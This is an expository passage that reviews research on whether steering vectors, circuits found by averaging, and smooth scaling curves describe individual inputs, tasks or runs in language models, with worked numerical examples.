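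Tan and colleagues also found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation is between dataset averages, so it does not show that the same inputs are anti-steerable in both models.

### Do better training prompts help?

The vector might be unreliable because the training prompts don't bring out the behaviour clearly enough. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat. They made seven types of training prompt by combining one or more of three components: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For each prompt type and behaviour, they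 built a vector from 250 training samples and tested it on 500 other questions.

All seven prompt types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. But depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of inputs moved in the wrong direction. If the effects were normally distributed, the mean would be only about 0.2 to 0.55 standard deviations above zero by the opposite-sign formula. For individual behaviours, the share of inputs that moved in the wrong direction ranged from 3% to 50%. Even among the six behaviours easiest to steer, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%.

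The seven prompt types also produced quite different vectors. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between two of them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet they tended to succeed on the same behaviours, and for many pairs of prompt types the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. In his thesis, Braun also calculated the correlation across individual inputs, which was much less consistent and negative for some pairs. Inferring from the correlation across datasets that two vectors work on the same inputs would therefore be an ecological error of the kind Robinson described.

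### An average that matches neither group

A small example shows how one vector can fail a large minority of inputs. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and there are two kinds of input. For 70% of inputs, the difference between showing the behaviour and not showing it is (5, 0). For the other 30% it is (−3, 4). The steering vector is

*v* = 0.7 × (5, 0) + 0.3 × (−3, 4) = (2.6, 1.2)

This is 25 degrees from the first kind of difference and 102 degrees from the second. We assume an input's behaviour improves by the distance the push moves it in the direction of its own difference, which is the dot product of *v* and *d*<sub>i</sub> divided by the length of *d*<sub>i</sub>.

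| Inputs | Own difference | Cosine with *v* | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | (5, 0) | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| 30% | (−3, 4) | −0.21 | −0.6 |
| Average | (2.6, 1.2) | 0.57 | 1.64 |

The average improvement is clearly positive, but 30% of inputs get worse. You couldn't predict this from the average cosine of 0.57, because it is slightly above the roughly 0.5 that Braun's figures imply for the easiest behaviours.

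In this model, the average improvement cannot be negative, however much the differences conflict. Because *v* is the average of the differences, its average dot product with them is ‖*v*‖². All the differences here have length 5, so the average improvement is ‖*v*‖²/5. A positive mean effect is therefore weak evidence that inputs share a direction. Real models do not follow this rule exactly, because later layers process the added vector differently for different inputs. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, Braun found that the mean effect was negative with some prompt types.

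### Two predictors of reliability

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a behaviour can be steered. One is the average cosine between the individual differences and *v*. The other is how well *v* separates the activations with the behaviour from those without it. To measure separation, they projected every activation onto the line through the two class means and calculated the discriminability index

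*d*′ = |*m*<sub>+</sub> − *m*<sub>−</sub>| / √((*s*<sub>+</sub>² + *s*<sub>−</sub>²)/2)

where *m*<sub>+</sub> and *m*<sub>−</sub> are the means of the two classes along the line, and *s*<sub>+</sub> and *s*<sub>−</sub> are their standard deviations. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, a share Φ(−*d*′/2) of each lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. This is 31% when *d*′ is 1 and 2% when *d*′ is 4. When the classes overlap heavily, an activation's position along *v* reveals little about whether the model is showing the behaviour, so moving it along *v* is less likely to change that behaviour.

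Across the 36 datasets, a higher value of either measure went with a larger mean effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Both measures describe whole datasets, so they can help a developer decide which behaviours to steer, but these correlations don't show which inputs will respond badly. Braun also cautions that the correlations don't establish cause, because a behaviour the model represents simply might produce both tidy activations and reliable steering.

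Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, replicated the pattern on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 datasets. The average cosine correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio, which divides ‖*v*‖² by the total variance within the two classes, correlated about as well, at 0.69 to 0.82. Both correlations remained strong after controls for the dataset or the layer. Because Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the slope of the average response, their results support using these two measures to predict average effects but do not test whether they predict effects on individual inputs.

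They also built artificial activations with a known true direction for the behaviour. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely *v* matched that direction. This suggests that the predictors work because they indicate whether averaging has recovered a shared direction, at least when one exists.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write open-ended answers while they steered it towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception and imitation of public figures. The gap between the two classes had a correlation of −0.05 with how strongly the answers showed the behaviour. With 50 behaviours, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with correlations of 0.6 or more. But the study also used a different measure, which ignores the spread within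 each class, so the classes could overlap even when the gap is large. It also measured the final strength of the trait rather than the change that steering caused. The result casts doubt on whether the predictors carry over to open-ended text, but does not test them directly.

Another diagnostic comes from Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, who applied a model's output layer directly to activations from earlier layers and counted how often this gave the right next word. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, this accuracy predicted the effect of steering with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa distinguishes three cases:

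- If even a small trained network cannot extract the concept at a given layer, no method is likely to steer it there.
- If the network can extract it but the output layer cannot, a difference of means usually fails, though a more flexible method might work.
- If the output layer can read the concept directly, a difference of means usually works.

The correlation was only 0.18 when Billa compared dissimilar tasks, such as arithmetic and geography. Differences between the tasks had hidden the relation, which became clear after he gave all the concepts the same number of answers and consistent prompt formats.

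### Choosing the vector for each input

If inputs need different pushes, the steering vector can vary with the input. The CHaRS method in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) divides the activations with and without a behaviour into clusters. It then calculates a shift for each starting cluster that moves it towards the target clusters, keeping the total movement small. Each new input receives a blend of these shifts, with more weight on the clusters nearest to its activation.

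However, such a blend can easily be close to the original vector. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves that the cluster shifts, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference of means. This holds no matter how the method matches the clusters, because the starting clusters average to one class mean and their targets average to the other. In the two-dimensional example, shifts of (5, 0) and (−3, 4) with weights of 70% and 30% average to the original (2.6, 1.2). An input therefore gets a different push only if the weights in its blend differ from the cluster sizes.

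With the standard settings, CHaRS's blended vectors barely differ from the difference of means. Makarov tested CHaRS on reducing toxic text in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B, and compared it with adding the difference of means at every layer. In all eight comparisons, the two methods were equivalent to within 10% for toxicity or 2% for a measure of fluency.

Makarov then built a version with 32 clusters that relies mainly on the clusters nearest each input. At high strength, toxicity was 37–39% lower than with the single vector on Gemma and 51–61% lower on Granite. But toxicity was also 14–30% lower with another version that pushed every input in nearly the same way. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding a better single direction, and Makarov leaves open how much comes from treating inputs differently.

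*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects one direction for each input instead of blending several. For each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between words, the method sorts activations into two to six clusters per class, pairs the clusters, and uses the direction that best fits the current activation. The paper tests this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with answers scored on being both true and informative. Over six models, the better version of IDEEA raised this score by an average of 34% relative to no steering. A method that adds one mean direction to each head raised it by 16%, and the strongest alternative, SEA, which applies the same transformation to every input, raised it by 17%.

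The gains behind these averages vary widely between models. Half of IDEEA's 34% comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score roughly doubled from a low starting point. Over the other five models, the average gains are 20% for IDEEA, 21% for SEA and 6% for the single mean direction. The results support choosing a direction based on the input over using one mean direction, although the mean direction did slightly better on two of the six models. They do not show that IDEEA is generally better than SEA. Because the scores are averages over questions, they also do not show whether IDEEA reduces the number of inputs that steering makes worse.

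CHaRS and IDEEA also rely on the assumption that inputs needing different pushes have different activations before steering. Both methods must choose a vector from the new input's current activation, because they cannot observe the difference that would produce the behaviour. If the two kinds of input in the earlier example had similar activations before steering, clustering those activations would not separate them by the push they need.

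The best layer for steering may also vary between inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) steers at a single layer but predicts which one to use for each input.

### When is a mean direction adequate?

Abdullaev and colleagues give a theoretical condition that justifies using a single vector to match the two groups. If the activations with and without the behaviour each form a single bell-shaped cloud, and the two clouds have the same size and shape, then adding the difference of means turns one into the other with the least total squared movement. This does not guarantee that the vector suits each input, because the pairs of activations within the clouds could still differ in many directions.

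The individual differences are a better test. A single vector should work well if they point in similar directions and have similar lengths, so that one strength suits most inputs. Braun found that the lengths were fairly consistent for all 36 behaviours, but the directions varied more for the behaviours that were hard to steer. Researchers can confirm the result by running the same new prompts with and without the vector and counting how often it has the opposite of the intended effect.

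The acceptable number of reversals depends on the vector's purpose. A developer who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less often may accept a vector that increases flattery on 10% of inputs, provided the increases are small. A vector with the same reversal rate would be a poor safeguard if it had to work on every dangerous request.

A vector that works on nearly every input may still be a poor guide to how the model produces the behaviour on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests vectors that make a model switch to a different task. In a Llama model and a Qwen model, the researchers replaced the activation at one layer with the one the model has when it performs the target task. This had almost no effect on the answer, and adding the steering vector at the scale of that natural change had almost none either. The vector changed the answer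 only at its conventional, much larger scale. Qwen also responded to equally large pushes in several of the comparison directions, but Llama did not respond to any. The vector can therefore control the answer at that layer without reproducing the change the model makes when it does the task on its own.

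## Does a circuit found by averaging describe any one example?

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a task. They usually find it by averaging importance scores over hundreds of examples. The resulting circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour over a whole dataset even if it combines two mechanisms that the model uses on different examples. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, because circuits that look different can do the same job.

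### How researchers find a circuit

The main components of a language model are attention heads and MLP blocks, layers of artificial neurons that process each position in the text separately. Each component can take the output of earlier ones as input, so the model forms a graph with components as nodes and connections as edges. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study because it is small, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in it.

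A popular test task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary". The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Score every edge on every example. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and on a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. She then replaces the signal on one edge with the corrupted signal and records how far the right answer's logit falls relative to the wrong one's. Faster methods estimate this change from gradients.
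2. Average each edge's scores over all the examples.
3. Keep the edges with the highest averages, adding more until the circuit is faithful enough.
4. Check the circuit's faithfulness on new examples.

Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit's edges carry their normal signals:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty))

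Here *m* is the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and "empty" means every edge carries the corrupted signal. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the second step assumes the model handles every example the same way, and that no later step tests this assumption. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are.

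Some invented scores show what the average can hide:

| | Edge P | Edge Q | Edge R | Edge S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of examples | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Second half of examples | 0 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A two-edge circuit would consist of P and Q, although no example depends on both. It would leave out R and S, which matter on every example. S has an average of zero because it helps on half of the examples and hurts on the other half.

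If only a tenth of the examples depended on Q, its average would be 1 and it would rank below R. The faithfulness test might not reveal that Q was left out. If the full model does equally well on every example, a circuit that works perfectly on 90% of them and not at all on the rest has a faithfulness of 0.9.

### A circuit that mixes two tasks

Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks on purpose to see what the procedure would return. One was arithmetic, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must then say what box D contains. They found three circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, each with 5% of the model's edges, and measured their faithfulness on both tasks:

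| Examples used to find the circuit | Arithmetic | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the model seems to use a different mechanism for each. The circuit from the mixture does well on both tasks, and nobody could tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. Of the edges in the mixture circuit, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found similar mixtures with other pairs of tasks, other models and other scoring methods.

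Because all three circuits are the same size, the edge counts also imply that the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges. It is still just as faithful on arithmetic, so more than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges were replaceable. A list of edges is therefore a poor guide to how many mechanisms there are.

### Variants of a single task

Nobody would mix arithmetic and entity binding by accident, but a dataset for one task could contain a similar mixture. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the subject matter or the number of people or items. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on comparable variants of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than the sampling error in the test prompts. These are the results for 136 pairs over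 three models:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Overall, 32% of pairs transfer both ways, but the share ranges from 14% for indirect objects to 100% for sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern.

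Some one-way failures may be small, and the threshold does not account for how the circuit can change with a new sample of prompts. Other failures are too large for this variation to matter. For example, in Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

### Grouping examples before averaging

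As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples into groups before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. Their automated version represents each example by the edges that account for 99% of its total score. It compresses each list of edges to 20 numbers and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar numbers.

On a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven clusters, each containing examples of only one task. Circuits from the sequence clusters had high faithfulness on sequence prompts and near-zero faithfulness on almost all the others, and the reverse held for the indirect-object clusters. When the researchers split the examples at random, every group and its circuit mixed the two tasks.

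Within a task, the method worked only in the clearest cases. For the seven pairs of variants that fail to transfer in either direction, at least 87% of examples fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random splits. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

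The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many variants each within-task mixture contained, because the automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters produced too many. Someone with an unlabelled dataset would not know that number. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses and leave open how to assign a new example to a cluster.

### Circuits that depend on the template

Researchers often generate a dataset by filling names and nouns into a few templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also varied with the template in a second model and in two other tasks.

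*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports similar clusters for indirect object identification, but the feature that separates them depends on the model. GPT-2 small is sensitive to which name comes first, while Pythia, a family of small models, is more sensitive to wording. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the two name orders as separate datasets because the important words swap places and their scores cannot be combined.

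Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. If so, a developer who edits a task's circuit to change a model's behaviour cannot be confident that the edit will work on an unfamiliar phrasing. Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have very few non-zero weights, which other researchers had found to have smaller circuits. These models still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

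### Consistency and specificity

Even if a task's circuit recurs in every example, it may not be informative about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both recurrence and informativeness on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these lists.

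They measured consistency as the share of a single example's list that the task's circuit covers. They measured specificity as the accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

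A circuit found by averaging over a task's examples describes individual examples well at the level of whole components, but it describes examples of other tasks almost as well. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing a task's circuit of neurons harms performance on that task more than on others, but the circuit contains hardly any of the neurons that score highest on a given example. Features that a second network extracts from the activations behaved much like neurons in the one model tested.

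Low consistency among neurons does not prove that the model uses a different method for each example. Adding 3 and 4 could involve different neurons from adding 70 and 20 even if the steps were the same. The circuit also depends on the scoring method. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave component-level circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number of units that appear in at least one of the circuits. One of those scoring methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56 on average.

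### The case for one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that differences between circuits can be what they call "phantom specialization". In their task, which involves only copying, the model receives five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from all four as a control. With three samples per condition and five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits. Their discovery method removes an edge if doing so barely changes the model's output.

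The circuits appeared to specialise. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference was larger than sampling error could explain. In the largest model, only 27% of a typical circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

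Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on other conditions by 81–97% as much as on their own band, whereas specialised edges would mainly have helped with words from their own band. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the remaining accuracy in the four larger models.

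Repeating the procedure on new samples from the same band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three attempts. Yet a circuit was about as accurate on test prompts from another sample as on those from its own sample, with ratios from 0.990 to 1.017. Much of the variation between circuits therefore appears even when the kind of input stays the same.

Their explanation is that models contain redundant routes. If either of two edges is sufficient, a method that removes edges one at a time will keep only one. Which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data, so different circuits can describe the same mechanism.

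To check that their test could detect specialisation, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. By disabling attention heads and MLP blocks separately, they confirmed in six models that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The main result also held for subject–verb agreement, where gains on other bands were 94–99% as large.

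In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. This is weak evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples, because they were 88–96% accurate on average, and circuits that accurate would match on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated.

The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the final word from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. The four larger models then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, the swap worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms could both produce such a state.

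### Do circuits that differ fail on the same examples?

Other work confirms that low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits, penalizing the reuse of edges from earlier ones. They found two circuits for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Each answered every test prompt correctly with the rest of the model's edges switched off. The near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between templates could therefore occur without any difference in mechanism, although it would be surprising if chance alone sorted the circuits so neatly by template.

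Even a single example may have more than one circuit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions in three small models. For a question about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", copying in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", makes the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

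Mahale responds directly to the phantom argument. The study keeps the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (identifying indirect objects) fixed, and varies choices that a competent analyst might make, such as the scoring method and the way of disabling edges. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. If these circuits were interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism, they should tend to fail on the same examples. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found 0.015.

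That is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it does not show that the model has thousands of mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits that small were right on about half of the examples, so they can hardly describe a mechanism. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger and more accurate circuits, but their remaining errors could come from how each analysis disabled the rest of the model, which varied between analyses.

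Both sides found ecological errors in their own pooled results. Across all five of Makou and colleagues' models, the share of a model's edges that were in its circuit correlated at 0.96 with the share of edges common to all conditions. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01. For 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, the pooled correlation vanished or reversed within models.

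Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location in the model, then counted how often two analyses gave different statements. Over all sizes, the statements differed for 73% of pairs of discovered circuits and 68% of pairs of random ones, so discovered circuits seemed less consistent than random ones. Among circuits of equal size, discovered circuits were more consistent, with statements differing for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random ones.

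### Telling several mechanisms from several descriptions

Suppose that two groups of examples produce different circuits. The most informative tests ask what happens when a circuit from one group meets examples from the other:

| Test | Separate mechanisms | One shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the circuits' edges | Low overlap | Overlap may also be low |
| Run each circuit on the other group | Fails both ways | Works both ways |
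| Remove one group's circuit from the full model | Harms mainly that group | Harms both groups or neither |
| Swap internal states before the answer forms | Output does not follow the swapped state | Output follows the swapped state |

By the second test, Rai and colleagues found separate mechanisms in seven pairs of variants, while Makou and colleagues found a shared mechanism across word frequencies. These results are compatible because changing how common the words are doesn't change the steps required, while changing the number of people in a sentence may. The two studies also agree where their tasks are most alike, since all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions.

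Running a circuit on new examples can still mislead when researchers keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges the discovery method rejected, as many do. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of their shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look complete.

A circuit can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the well-known circuit for identifying indirect objects on prompts that mention both names more than once. The circuit supposedly works by ruling out the repeated name, which should fail when both names are repeated. Yet it solved the prompts easily, and on one set its logit difference was 2.6 times the full model's. Nainani and colleagues found that switching off the other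 edges for the test had removed the signals about the second repeated name, which made the task easier for the circuit than for the full model. Transfer tests should therefore check that a circuit matches the model, including its mistakes, and not only that it gets the right answer.

The third test, removing components from the full model, avoids that problem. Makou and colleagues used it to confirm the two rules in their artificial case. The test is most convincing when each removal lowers performance on one group but not the other. If removing a circuit lowers performance on neither group, the model may be using a redundant route instead.

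The answer also depends on how finely researchers describe a mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a circuit has different valid interpretations at different levels of abstraction, and that different circuits can share an interpretation. For example, "find the name that appears once" could describe two circuits that do this in different steps. Researchers who claim that a model has one mechanism therefore need to specify the level of description.

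To check whether an average circuit describes a particular prompt, a researcher can run the circuit on that prompt and compare its output with the full model's. Wu and colleagues show that the usual faithfulness ratio is unreliable for this comparison. Suppose the full model's preference for the right answer changes by 0.01 between the corrupted and normal prompts, and the circuit's changes by 0.05. Faithfulness is then 5, which looks like a serious failure, although the outputs differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues found such extreme ratios even when they built the circuit from the single example being tested, so averaging could not have caused them. The raw difference between the two outputs is a better measure.

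## Do smooth scaling curves describe any single task or training run?

Many scaling curves are smooth because they average over a large number of tasks or training runs. Individual tasks may improve at very different rates or in sudden jumps, and the average can follow a formula that fits none of them. Such a curve is often useful for predicting later averages, but not for predicting the results of a single task or run.

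### Averaged learning curves in psychology

Averaging can distort curves even when they all have the same shape, so Estes's 1956 warning about averaged learning curves applies to more than people who discover a rule suddenly. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* describes five people who differ in ability but whose error rates rise equally fast as problems get harder.

Suppose each person's error rate is σ(*x* − *c*), where σ is the logistic function, *x* is the difficulty of the problem and *c* is the person's ability. If the five abilities are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the slope at the midpoint is 0.25 for each person's curve but only 0.10 for the average curve. Someone who fitted the average would greatly underestimate how sensitive each person is to difficulty.

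Fitting each individual separately is also risky, since one person's data may be too noisy to fit a curve reliably. Estes and Maddox (2005) treated the choice between average and individual fits as a trade-off between risks in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*. Researchers who study language models can often avoid this trade-off by running the same model on the same task many times.

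### How exponentials average into a power law

If a program can check answers, a developer can have a model attempt a problem *k* times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Researchers who tried this on mathematics and coding problems found that the average success rate rose with *k*, and that −log(average success rate) approximately followed a power law, *ak*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the benchmark. When failures are rare, −log(average success rate) is close to the average failure rate.

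Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is puzzling. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls exponentially with *k* and so eventually much faster than any power law.

The explanation is that *p* differs between problems. In the simplest case, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average failure rate is

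∫ (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

This is close to a power law with exponent −1. Here is how it compares with individual problems:

| Chance of success per attempt | All fail in 1 attempt | All fail in 10 | All fail in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| *p* = 0.05 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| *p* = 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| Average over evenly spread *p* | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

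Going from 10 attempts to 100 cuts the average failure rate by a factor of about nine. It cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100 for the problem with *p* = 0.05, but by less than 10% for the problem with *p* = 0.001.

The average falls slowly because the problems that remain unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. If *p* is evenly spread, the average *p* of the unsolved problems is 1/12 after 10 attempts and 1/102 after 100. Each further attempt therefore solves, on average, a smaller share of the remaining problems, even though the model's chance of solving any given problem has not changed.

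For large *k*, only problems with *p* near zero matter. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of *p* near zero is *Cp*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, the average failure rate approaches

*C* Γ(*b*) *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where Γ is the gamma function. To see why, note that (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is close to e<sup>−*kp*</sup> when *p* is small, and that integrating *Cp*<sup>*b*−1</sup>e<sup>−*kp*</sup> over *p* gives this expression. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this form.

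They checked the explanation on Pythia models attempting 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, the average followed a power law, and the distribution of *p* had the predicted shape near zero. The same was true of repeated attempts to jailbreak most of the models they examined. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average resistance to jailbreaking fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there were no prompts with *p* near zero to slow the decline.

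The exponent *b* therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. If the benchmark's designers removed every problem with *p* below 0.01, the curve would eventually change from a power law to an exponential, even though the model had not changed. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because designers deliberately choose problems that vary in difficulty.

### Fitting the distribution instead of the average

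Researchers usually estimate *b* by computing the average success rate for several values of *k* and drawing a straight line through the results on log axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the problems' individual values of *p*, then use it to calculate the average success rate for any *k*.

A researcher with 1,000 samples per problem cannot measure a *p* below about 0.001, but values in that range determine the exponent. The method therefore chooses a distribution whose share below that limit matches the share of problems with no successes. On artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's, so it needed between 100 and 10,000 times less computing power for the same accuracy. On the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents when they used all the samples.

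The method still depends on an assumed shape for the unobservable part of the distribution. A problem the model can never solve looks the same in the data as one it solves once in a million attempts. If 5% of problems are impossible, the average failure rate levels off at 5%, and a forecast based on every *p* being positive will miss this.

### Why a sum of power laws gets steeper

A pooled curve can also mislead when every unit follows a power law of its own. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, considers the "alignment burden" of a risk such as sycophancy, meaning the effort needed to keep that risk below a fixed level. Suppose the burden of risk *r* grows with model size *N* as *a*<sub>r</sub>*N*<sup>α<sub>r</sub></sup>, and a researcher measures only the total over all risks. The slope of the total on log axes is then

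α<sub>eff</sub>(*N*) = Σ *w*<sub>r</sub> α<sub>r</sub>

where *w*<sub>r</sub> is risk *r*'s share of the total at size *N*. As *N* grows, the risks with larger exponents make up more of the total, so the slope rises. Canale shows that it rises, per unit of ln *N*, at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents under the weights *w*<sub>r</sub>. The total is therefore a true power law only if all the exponents are the same. Otherwise, a straight line fitted to small models has too low a slope and predicts too little burden for every larger model.

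For example, suppose there are two risks with burdens *N*<sup>0.1</sup> and 0.01*N*<sup>0.7</sup>, and someone draws a line through the totals at *N* = 1 and *N* = 1,000:

| | *N* = 1 | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing risk | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Fast-growing risk | 0.01 | 1.3 | 158 |
| Total | 1.01 | 3.3 | 162 |
| Straight line on log axes | 1.01 | 3.3 | 10.5 |

At *N* = 1,000,000 the line is too low by a factor of about 15. The fast-growing risk made up only 1% of the burden in the smallest model, and the line's exponent of 0.17 describes neither risk.

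The proposition assumes that each risk keeps growing as a power law with a fixed exponent. If some risks level off or disappear in larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate the total instead. In the example, if the fast-growing risk stopped growing at *N* = 1,000, the true total at *N* = 1,000,000 would be 5.2, about half of what the line predicts. Canale also proves that overlooking some risks lowers the estimated exponent further if the overlooked risks grow at least as fast as the detected ones. This may not hold if the risks that are hardest to detect grow slowest.

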